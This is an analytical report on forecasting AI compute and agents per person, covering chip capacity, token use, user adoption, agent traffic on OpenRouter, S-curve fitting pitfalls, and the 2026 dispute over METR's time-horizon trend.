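Counting tokens avoids having to decide what counts as an agent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips could produce 150,000 to 7 million output tokens a month per person. The estimate covers only those chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The low end is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, and the high end is for requests with 8,000. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the chips could produce about 6 billion tokens a second, or about 2 million a month per person.

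At GPT-5's rate of token use on METR's software tasks, 150,000 tokens would be equivalent to 9 to 90 minutes of a person's work, and seven million tokens would be equivalent to 7 to 70 hours. The Blackwell chips alone could therefore have given everyone alive somewhere between one short task and nearly two working weeks of software work each month.

By the same estimate, the chips could have served 570 million concurrent sessions with short inputs at 35 tokens a second each, or one for every 14 people. With very long inputs, they could have served 14 million at that speed, or one for every 570 people.

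Li measured growth of 4.6× a year in capacity for agents' work and 2.6× a year in 8-bit compute, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that gain continued for five years, it would multiply the number of agents per H100e by 17. It probably will not continue at that rate, because much of it seems to come from Blackwell chips replacing Hoppers. In results reported by Wccftech, a GB300 runs 41 times as many agents as an H200, a late Hopper chip, although its rated 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Memory and the connections between chips probably explain most of the difference. For a model of fixed size, Epoch AI expects a lower long-run rate of 3.4× a year. This is the growth rate of arithmetic speed, which would eventually become the limit because memory bandwidth has been growing faster, at 4.1× a year.

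Combining these conversions with the compute projections gives a forecast of AI worker-equivalents per person. In the October 2025 estimate, 480,000 H100e supported 7 million worker-equivalents, or about 15 per H100e. If compute grows 2.5× a year to reach 0.17 H100e per person at the end of 2030, and 44% of it runs models as OpenAI's chips did in 2025, the world would have about 1.1 worker-equivalents per person. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the conversion, the result ranges from 0.06 to 47. The choice of growth factor changes compute per person in 2030 about sevenfold, while the conversion interval spans a factor of 750. Better measurements of how many tokens models need for ordinary work would therefore improve forecasts like this more than better data on chip sales.

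### What counts as one system

Most people would agree that a program writing code for an hour without interruption is one running AI system. Other cases are harder.

A data centre loads a model's weights into a rack of chips once, and the rack then produces the next token for many users in the same step. Epoch AI calculated that, in theory, the total output of a rack of 72 GB200 chips with 8,000-token inputs keeps rising until about 870 requests are running together. After that, adding users only makes each of them wait longer. With 25,000-token inputs, that point comes at 130 requests. A forecaster could count this as one AI system or hundreds, depending on whether the unit is the model, the rack or the session. Sessions are the better choice for most purposes, because each one uses its own tokens and memory and can work on a different problem.

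Even so, an open chat is not always running. A person may read an answer for five minutes before typing again, and during that time the chips serve other users. If ChatGPT handled 4 billion messages a day and wrote 4,000 tokens for each at 35 tokens a second, about 5 million answers would be in progress at once on average, and far more conversations would be open.

This problem is worse for agents. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that a session alternates between asking the model for output, running tools and waiting. An agent that checks a mailbox every morning might exist for a year but run for only a few hours in total. While it waits, it needs no arithmetic, and providers can move its stored context from the AI chips' memory to cheaper memory, so chips place almost no limit on the number of idle agents. Epoch AI's definition excludes such agents because it requires a continuously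 running session, but a forecast of trillions of agents probably has to include them.

Swarms raise a different problem for counting sessions. SemiAnalysis describes how one session can launch many short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context. If a coding agent starts 50 of them to search a large program for one bug, the session count rises from 1 to 51, although the user still has one task and will get one answer. Some of the 50 may also repeat each other's work. Worker-equivalents handle this better, provided the forecaster counts all the tokens the swarm used. If the 51 sessions together use 10 million tokens to find a bug that a person would have found in an hour, they have done one hour of human work.

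Counting in worker-equivalents also gives sensible results for the thousand chats and the idle agent, because it depends on how much work gets done. But it requires converting tokens into human work, and nobody has measured that conversion rate well outside software. A count of concurrent sessions doesn't need this conversion and follows more directly from the hardware, but it is much more loosely related to useful work.

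Dividing total token traffic by the divisors in the October 2025 estimate would also give far too many workers, because those divisors are for tokens that a model generates. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already seen, because an agent sends its growing history back to the model with each new request, so these totals don't show that agents do five times as much work. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token when it analysed Meta's token use. At that ratio, using total traffic would overstate the number of workers 26-fold.

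### Counts of agents and executives' ratios

Some published figures are direct counts of agents rather than calculations from hardware. China had 4.95 million active AI agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). With a population of about 1.4 billion, that is one agent for every 280 people in 2026 and one for every seven in 2030. The implied growth is 2.5× a year, which matches the growth in additions to AI compute since 2024, although this may be a coincidence. People can check the forecast in 2030, but the result will depend heavily on how often an agent has to run to count as active.

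Executives' ratios, by contrast, express expectations about how companies will work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI agents would run on, has talked about 100 agents for every employee. Downing reports that the chief executive of Futurum, a technology research firm, expects agents' token use to reach ten times that of humans "eventually". To turn Huang's ratio into a forecast, someone would have to specify which employees it covers, by what date, and how busy each agent would be.

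The last of these makes the most difference. If each of the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States had 100 agents, there would be 10 billion agents. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, so each agent could run for only about 4 to 24 minutes a day, even if American knowledge workers were the only people using those chips. If the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, each could run for about four and a half hours a day.

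## How many people use AI, and how much

The chip supply limits how many AI systems can run, but it doesn't determine what share of people use AI or how many tokens each user consumes. AI companies publish user counts every few months, but they count over different periods and seldom report usage per user.

### Counting users

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

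Google also builds AI into its search engine. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot, had more than 1 billion monthly users. AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

| Product | Users | Period | Share of 8.3 billion people |
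|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | Week | 14% |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | Month | 12% |
| AI Mode in Google Search | over 1 billion | Month | 12% |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | over 2.5 billion | Month | 30% |

The share for AI Overviews is much higher because people don't have to choose to use them. Someone who searches for a train timetable may get an AI summary without wanting one. The chatbot figures are the better guide for most questions about AI per person.

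Many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, so adding these counts would count them twice. The two chatbots would have 1.2 billion users between them if every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, and 2.2 billion, or 27% of the world's population, if nobody used both. That range is too low for a monthly figure, because ChatGPT must have more users in a month than in a week. It also leaves out people who use only other chatbots, including most users in mainland China, where neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot.

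The number of AI users depends heavily on the period over which they are counted. Everyone who uses a chatbot in a given day also counts as a weekly and a monthly user, so a longer period always gives an equal or larger number. The share of people who have ever used AI is the largest, and it hardly ever falls, because someone who tries a chatbot once and gives up still counts. A forecaster who fits a trend to that share would not notice if people had stopped using AI.

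Growth rates also depend on whether users are counted daily or monthly. Pichai said in July that the Gemini app's daily users had tripled in a year. Its monthly users almost certainly grew more slowly. If they had also tripled, to 950 million, the app would have had about 320 million in mid-2025, but it already had 650 million that autumn.

AI use at work looks lower than the consumer figures might suggest. The security company LayerX found in May 2026 that only about 18% of employees at large organisations used AI tools in a given week, according to PPC Land's *agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as zapier traffic drops*. However, some people use personal accounts for work. An OpenAI economist estimated that about 30% of consumer ChatGPT use is work-related, according to Lagonsin's *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work* (2026).

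### How fast adoption is growing

OpenAI's Adam Fry said in early November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). At that pace, the user count would grow about 3× in a year. But OpenAI had announced 900 million weekly users in February, and growth from there to 1.2 billion in December is only 1.4× to 1.5× a year.

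The longer window is more trustworthy. Fry's figures are rounded, and if each is correct only to the nearest 100 million, the annual rate could be anything from 1.7× to about 5×. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also announced more than a billion active users by the end of July. Either growth nearly stopped in August or users were counted differently in the two announcements.

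One company's growth also includes people who switch from a competitor. Rijo cites estimates from the audience measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Gemini's gain in users therefore overstates the growth in overall AI use, although nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

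ChatGPT's weekly users can't keep growing at either rate for long. They already make up 14% of the world's population, so that share can grow at most sevenfold, and less in practice because the population includes babies and people without an internet connection. At 3× a year, weekly users would outnumber the world's population by late 2028, and at 1.45× a year, by around 2032.

Tokens per user has no such limit, only practical ones such as cost. Token traffic can also grow much faster than the number of people who use an app. The Gemini app's monthly users rose 1.5-fold in a year, while traffic through Google's API rose about 4.6-fold, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. The app and the API are different products, so these figures don't show that each Gemini user became three times as active.

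In February, ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, together about 6.6% of its weekly users. By December, the paying share was about 8%. People who pay probably use ChatGPT more, so use per person may be rising too, though much less than API traffic.

### The average user and the typical user

Tokens per user is a mean, the total number of tokens divided by the number of users. The median, which half of users exceed, is a much better measure of what a typical person does. For AI use, the two can differ greatly.

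Suppose that ten people each have one conversation with an AI system per day. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) has data that suggest realistic sizes for these conversations. In October, customers who behaved like people used about 3,500 tokens per request and 6 turns per conversation. Those who behaved like AI agents used 86,200 tokens and 112 turns. If each turn is one request, a chat takes about 21,000 tokens and an agent's session about 9.7 million. (Multiplying averages in this way gives only a rough size.)

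| Tokens per person per day | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people chat | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Nine chat, one runs an agent session | 984,000 | 21,000 |
| Nine chat, one runs ten agent sessions | 9.7 million | 21,000 |

Mean use rises about 460-fold from the first row to the last, even though nine of the ten people use the same amount of AI throughout. The mean is the right number for estimating how much compute the group needs, but it poorly describes how much AI most of its members have.

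The median is lower still when it includes everyone alive, because the median person in a population uses no AI unless more than half the population does. Exponential View estimates a world mean of about 1.6 million tokens a month per person, but the median person probably did not use a chatbot last week.

Companies differ just as widely in how much AI they use. Pichai said that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year. A trillion tokens a year is about 2.7 billion a day, equivalent to as many as 130,000 of the chats in the example. According to OpenAI data reported by PPC Land, a company in the top tenth produces about eight times as many output tokens as the typical company, and almost twelve times as many in the information sector.

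The same data indicate that the gap is widening, but the growth figures are hard to reconcile with its current size. Output has reportedly grown more than seventeenfold at the top companies since April 2025 and roughly doubled at the typical one. If both figures covered the same period, the top companies would have started slightly below the typical company, given today's eightfold gap. OpenAI may have ranked companies by their recent use and then looked back at their history, or the doubling may have happened over a shorter period. The eightfold gap is safer to use than the growth figures.

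### Where the chips are, and who uses them

A world average also hides differences between countries. The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Applying those shares to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives a rough distribution by country.

| | Share of compute | Share of population | People per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
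| United States | 72% | 4% | 24 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 700 |
| All other countries | 18% | 79% | 1,800 |
| World | 100% | 100% | 410 |

The world average is far from the figure for any of these groups. Most people live in the "other" group, which combines countries with large data centres and countries with almost none.

Ordinary internet servers are distributed even more unevenly. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, reports that in 2024 the United States had 200 times as many secure internet servers per head as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These servers mostly host websites, so the ratios reflect digital infrastructure in general rather than AI chips. The World Bank also reports that 77% of rented data-centre capacity is in high-income countries and less than 0.1% is in low-income ones.

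A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it, though. A student in Kenya who asks ChatGPT a question uses chips that are probably in another country, and doesn't pay for them directly. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. The 72% of compute in the United States is therefore used to serve people in many countries, as well as for the training and research that AI developers do there.

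Cloud services spread compute more widely than chip ownership does, but still mostly to richer countries. In 2023, other high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries 0% after rounding.

Those percentages cover spending on all cloud computing, and they probably understate how many people in poorer countries use AI. About 92% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so their use is not counted as a purchase by their country. Free access may be limited, however. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, since 9 October. Two countries where the same share of people use AI could therefore differ greatly in tokens per user and in the quality of the models used.

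A forecast of compute per person can count either the compute located in a country or the compute its residents use. The first is relevant to the country's electricity demand and to who controls the chips. The second is closer to what most people mean by having AI, but it is much harder to measure because providers seldom publish token traffic by country. OpenRouter is a partial exception. About half of its traffic comes from the United States, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese report on its data. That is well below the American share of chips, but about 12 times the American share of the world's population.

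### Agents now use more tokens than people

OpenRouter separates people's traffic from agents' traffic by giving each API key (the code that identifies a customer's account or program) a score from 0 to 1. The score is based on seven signals, including how often the key is used to call tools and the time between its requests. Keys that score at least 0.5 count as agentic, those below 0.25 count as human, and the rest count as mixed.

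In October, agentic keys used a tool in 80% of their requests, compared with 1% for human keys. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human keys. The categories seem to separate two quite different kinds of use, but they describe behaviour rather than who is responsible for it, so a programmer who watches every step of a coding agent still has an agentic key.

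In October, Downing reported 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans, but 凤凰网 dates the comparison to 10 August 2026. The numbers are almost certainly daily averages, although some accounts treat them as weekly. They add up to 8.7 trillion, which is close to OpenRouter's daily total in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, about 250 trillion a month by early September, or roughly 8 trillion a day.

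Agents first used more tokens than humans on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, when each group used about half a trillion a day. By 10 August, agents' use had grown 14-fold and humans' 2.8-fold. The gap has since widened, and agentic keys used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys in the week of 23 November. Agentic keys accounted for 79% of all tokens in November, up from 8% in October 2025 and 19% in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports the October 2025 figure.

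Other measures make agents look less dominant:

| Agentic keys' share on OpenRouter, November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 79% |
| Spending | 54% |
| Requests | 21% |

Rereading accounts for most of agents' share of tokens. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, which leaves about 900 output tokens in an average request. Providers charge far less for input they have already processed and stored. By early November, the price per million tokens was $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys. At those prices, using 8.3 times as many tokens costs about 2.4 times as much.

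OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. In the summer its chief operating officer estimated that it handled about 1% of the world's inference. Its customers are mostly developers and companies, while people who use ChatGPT or the Gemini app don't go through it. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT produced 16 trillion output tokens a day in September 2025, more than ten times the number used through human keys on OpenRouter almost a year later. Humans must therefore have a larger share of the world's tokens than of OpenRouter's.

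OpenRouter has also grown unusually fast. It processed about 39 times as many tokens in the week of 9 November as in the same week a year earlier, while Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter. Some of OpenRouter's growth probably comes from customers who moved there to use cheap open-weight models, which handled 73% of its tokens that week. Its data are good evidence that agents can quickly overtake people where developers adopt them, but weak evidence of how large the gap is worldwide.

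### Forecasts that start from the number of users

A common way to forecast demand for AI is to project the number of users and multiply by tokens per user. Agents make this much less reliable, because their tokens don't grow in step with the number of people. The intensity term from the earlier identity can be split in two:

tokens per person = adoption share × (tokens from chats per user + tokens from agents per user)

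Reading speed limits only the tokens from chats.

A forecast of AI use can be far too low if it ignores the growth of agentic use. In February 2026, human and agentic traffic on OpenRouter totaled about 1 trillion tokens a day, and human use grew 2.8-fold by August. A forecaster who correctly predicted that growth and applied it to the total would have forecast 2.8 trillion tokens a day, but the actual total was 8.7 trillion, about three times as much. Similarly, scaling Google's API traffic by a year's growth in Gemini app users would have given a forecast of about 11 billion tokens a minute, when the actual figure was nearly 32 billion.

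Forecasters can also make the opposite error and overestimate how much new users will add to total use. In the example where nine people chat and one runs an agent, mean use is 984,000 tokens a day. If ten more people join and only chat, the number of users doubles but total use rises by about 2%. A forecaster who multiplied the new number of users by the old mean would expect total use to double. Late adopters may well resemble the nine who chat more than the one who runs an agent, since the people keenest to run agents have probably started already. User growth could then add very little to demand for compute.

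Agents' use is therefore better forecast separately, perhaps from company spending on agents, than as part of the average user's use. There is also some evidence from spending that intensity of use can fall as well as rise. PPC Land cites a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders in which 49% had scaled back their use of agents when running costs exceeded the value delivered. On OpenRouter, spending has not kept pace with token use since early October.

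## Growth curves that level off

Most of the projections so far use the same growth factor every year. Forecasters who expect growth to slow, as it has for many household goods, usually fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, instead. It starts out much like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. To draw one, a forecaster needs to know the height of the ceiling, but data from the early years of growth contain very little information about it.

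### Four curves

In the formulas below, Y₀ is the starting value, L is the ceiling and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Where the yearly increase is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Y = Y₀ × e^(rt) | Nowhere, because it keeps rising |
| Logistic | Y = L / (1 + (L/Y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)) | 50% of the ceiling |
| Gompertz | Y = L × e^(−b × e^(−ct)), with b = ln(L/Y₀) | 37% of the ceiling |
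| Bass | Y = L × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)) | Somewhat below 50% of the ceiling |

In the exponential, r is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. At 2.5× a year, r is about 0.92.

The logistic curve starts at nearly the same growth rate as the exponential, r, but growth slows as the quantity, Y, approaches its ceiling, L. Its growth rate is r × (1 − Y/L), so the quantity grows at 90% of the full rate at a tenth of the ceiling and at half the full rate at half the ceiling. The yearly increase peaks at this halfway point, called the inflection point. The curve is symmetric around it, so getting from 50% to 90% of the ceiling takes as long as getting from 10% to 50%.

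The Gompertz curve has a growth rate of c × ln(L/Y), which falls by the same percentage every year from the start, and the curve approaches its ceiling slowly. The parameter c determines how quickly growth slows, but it is easy to mistake for the logistic's r. If a quantity starts at 1% of its ceiling and c is 0.4, the initial growth rate is 0.4 × ln 100, or 1.84, equivalent to more than sixfold growth a year.

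The marketing scholar Frank Bass designed his curve in 1969 for first purchases of new products. People who haven't yet bought the product do so at a yearly rate of p + q × Y/L, where p reflects people deciding on their own, q reflects the influence of earlier buyers, and Y/L is the number of buyers so far as a share of the ceiling. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, sales peak after about six years, when the number of buyers has reached 46% of the ceiling. The Bass curve suits adoption share because each person adopts only once, but it suits tokens and compute much less well because existing users can always use more.

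### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and follow logistic curves with the same growth rate r, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 10, a tenth of its ceiling, the second is at about 10.9. An exponential with the same start and r would be at 11. The two logistic curves separate clearly only later. When the first reaches 50, the second is at about 90.

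In practice the two curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster has to estimate r from the same data. If r were 3.6% lower for the curve with the higher ceiling, both would reach 10 on the same date, and they would never be more than about 2.5% apart before then. For a quantity growing 2.50× a year, lowering r by 3.6% would reduce growth to 2.42× a year. The errors in chip sales estimates are probably many times larger than these differences.

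*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect data may not be enough to predict where growth will level off. Three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic. The paper constructs a sigmoid that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Before that point, a forecaster cannot tell one ceiling from another ten times as high, however much data is available. New technologies could behave similarly if the first users differ from later ones. For example, usage by developers who run coding agents all day may be a poor guide to how many agents everyone else will eventually want.

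The effect of leveling off on forecasts of compute per person depends on how far ahead they extend. The table below shows logistic curves with different ceilings. Each starts from 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an initial growth factor of 2.5× and a constant population of 8.5 billion.

| Ceiling (H100e per person) | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
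| 10 | 0.17 | 6 |
| None | 0.17 | 17 |

A ceiling of one H100e per person or more hardly affects the forecast for 2030. By 2035, the forecasts with ceilings of one and ten H100e per person differ almost sevenfold, and today's sales data give no reason to prefer either. The objection that growth must level off is therefore much weaker against a five-year forecast than against a ten-year one, unless there is a reason to expect a low ceiling.

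Forecasts of adoption share are easier because the ceiling can't be higher than 100%. ChatGPT's weekly users make up about 14% of the world's population and have been growing about 1.45× a year. If that is the current growth rate, a logistic curve gives 48% of the population in December 2030 with a ceiling of 100%, 41% with a ceiling of 60%, and 28% with a ceiling of 30%. An exponential gives 62%. These estimates differ by about a factor of two, which is a small range for a forecast with an unknown ceiling.

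### How much of the curve is enough

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to measure how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive. They varied the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95%. The estimate becomes more precise when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) used Debecker and Modis's tables for American oil produced by traditional methods, where the data covered 85% of the fitted curve, and obtained an uncertainty of 2.8%.

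The rule is hard to apply to a technology that is still growing quickly, because a forecaster must already know roughly where the ceiling is to know that the data cover half of the curve. The tables also don't include the risk that the real process follows some other curve, since the simulated data came from logistic curves.

Fitting programs also tend to set the ceiling too low. Modis warns that they flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he usually fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

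The estimated inflection point also tends to fall close to the date of the forecast. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as data were added, until the real one had passed. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) may have the same problem. It fits a sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems, using data up to 2023, and estimates that the current wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024.

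A logistic curve can fit past data closely and still give unreliable forecasts. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French infection counts from March 2020. The extrapolations changed greatly depending on the last day included, even though R², a common measure of fit, was above 0.99 every time.

#### When growth has already slowed

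Once growth has begun to slow, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling from the slowdown. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell* (2019) rearranges the logistic equation to give

ceiling = current level × r / (r − current growth rate)

where r is the growth rate at the start. The result is extremely sensitive when the two rates are close together. If growth slowed from 2.5× to 2.45× a year, the formula would put the ceiling at about 45 times the current level. If it slowed to 2.4×, the ceiling would be only 22 times the current level. Among the countries whose solar markets the paper examined, only Germany had slowed in a way that allowed an adequate estimate.

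Growth in AI chip sales has slowed much more than that, from about 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since. Growth on a logistic curve slows gradually, but sales growth fell abruptly and then held steady while quarterly additions grew roughly tenfold. Applying the formula despite this mismatch gives a ceiling for quarterly additions of about twice their current level.

Epidemics can slow in the same misleading way. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first COVID-19 wave in Spain, where a lockdown had begun to slow the growth in cases by late March. In their model, such a slowdown can lead either to a peak or to continued exponential growth at a lower rate. Using data up to 29 March, they found a 26% chance that the measures in place would produce a peak at all. Cases peaked around 18 April, possibly because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March.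 The forecasts remained highly uncertain even when they used error-free simulated data.

Forecasters can show how the result changes across several ceilings. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a valuation of Facebook, did this for the company's user numbers. It fitted a logistic curve for the base case, then fixed the ceiling at higher values from the 80% and 95% confidence limits and refitted the rest of the curve.

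### A forecast of trillions of agents

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these curves to forecast trillions of AI agents worldwide by 2036. It defines agents very broadly, including chatbots, AI embedded in devices and small software services. Its starting figure of 50 billion agents in 2026 is about 10,000 times the 4.95 million active agents that TechNode reported for China.

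Their exponential forecast multiplies the number of internet-connected devices by the number of agents per device. Devices start at 25 billion and grow 5% a year. Agents per device follow the formula 2 × 50^(t/10), which rises from 2 in 2026 to 100 in 2036. The result for 2036 is

25 billion × 1.05¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 4.1 trillion

Devices increase only 1.6-fold over the decade, while agents per device increase 50-fold.

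For the logistic forecast, they set the ceiling at 5 trillion and r at 0.4. Since the ceiling is 100 times the starting value, the result for 2036 is

5 trillion / (1 + 99 × e^(−4)) ≈ 1.8 trillion

The ceiling accounts for less than half of the difference between these results. The exponential forecast grows 1.55× a year, but an r of 0.4 corresponds to only 1.49×, which would give 2.7 trillion agents in 2036 with no ceiling. The logistic curve doesn't reach its inflection point until mid-2037, after the forecast ends.

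The Gompertz formula appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it is

agents = L × e^(−e^(B − rt)), with B = ln(L/Y₀)

Because e^B equals 100, the formula gives 5 trillion × e^(−100) at t = 0, or effectively no agents. It doesn't reach the 50 billion agents it was supposed to give for 2026 until late 2033. Taking the logarithm twice, so that B = ln(ln(L/Y₀)), would fix this and give the standard Gompertz curve.

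| Forecast | Agents in 2026 | Agents in 2036 | Agents per person in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50 billion | 4.1 trillion | 460 |
| Logistic | 50 billion | 1.8 trillion | 200 |
| Gompertz, as printed | almost none | 0.8 trillion | 90 |
| Gompertz, standard form | 50 billion | 4.6 trillion | 520 |

(The last column assumes 8.9 billion people.)

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues describe the exponential as an upper bound and the Gompertz curve as a more gradual path. With their parameters, however, the corrected, standard Gompertz curve ends above the exponential, and it rises from 50 billion to about 230 billion agents in the first year. They probably used 0.4 in both curves as if it meant the same thing, but in a Gompertz curve it sets how quickly growth slows.

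Their sensitivity test is also difficult to reproduce. They report that changing growth rates by 1% alters the number of agents by up to 30%. But adding one percentage point to the yearly growth of both devices and agents per device raises the exponential result by about 18%, and subtracting one point lowers it by about 15%. The 30% may refer to the gap between the high and low cases, which is about a third of the central forecast.

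Either way, the test does not vary the ceiling or the path of agents per device. The forecast depends mainly on these two inputs, and Refai-Ahmed and colleagues assume both. If agents per device reached 10 instead of 100, the exponential forecast would fall from 4.1 trillion to 0.4 trillion. The logistic forecast would be 0.7 trillion with a ceiling of 1 trillion and 2.6 trillion with a ceiling of 50 trillion.

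The assumed values match the top of the ranges in the earlier forecasts they cite, which were 50 to 100 agents per device and 2 to 5 trillion agents by 2036. Their result therefore adds almost no independent evidence for those forecasts. They say they validated the model against industry data for 2015 to 2023, but those data could hardly test how many AI agents each device will have in 2036. Unlike the economist Zvi Griliches in his work on hybrid corn, they also do not derive the parameters from causes such as profitability.

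### A dispute over task lengths

A 2026 dispute over METR's time horizon, a measure of AI abilities, involved many of the same fitting problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. In 2025, METR found that AI models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

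Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which meant growth had already begun to slow. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units are apparently minutes squared, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

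This comparison strongly favours the logistic curve because of how each curve was fitted. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by about 14 minutes. For an early model with a horizon of one minute, a curve that predicts five times that is off by only 4 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the influence to the few most recent models, where a small bend in the curve matters most. The logistic curve also has the advantage of an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

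Ge and colleagues also fitted a model in which ability is the product of two parts, the underlying language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning. The error was 204 when both parts followed logistic curves and 2,875 when both followed exponentials. But the exponential version includes something very close to METR's single exponential as a special case, so it could have achieved an error of about 340. It did much worse because they estimated it by a different method, fitting it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The errors therefore reflect the estimation method as well as the shape of the curve.

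Ge and colleagues use the two-part model to prove that if several technologies each follow a logistic curve and multiply one another's effects, total progress can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. A trend that has been smooth so far can therefore still level off if no new technology arrives to continue it.

#### What the next models showed

The main reply used new data. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models around the time the paper appeared, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argued that these had effectively debunked it. On 20 February, METR added results for one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon, as later corrected, was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

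That result is far above the fitted logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection point, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5's result, its ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given only about 4 hours by February 2026 if extended from GPT-5's level. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the new model seems to have beaten both curves by a wide margin.

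*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, with the time horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted did not happen. Their broader claim, that the data available in early 2026 could not rule out levelling off, is harder to dismiss, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would also fit the newer results. METR says it avoids logistic fits because small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

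Testing curves on data not used to fit them is a fairer way to compare them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this for four measures of AI ability, using data since 2023. Three of the four, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, show progress speeding up. For those three, two separate straight lines, one before the change and one after, gave the best predictions.

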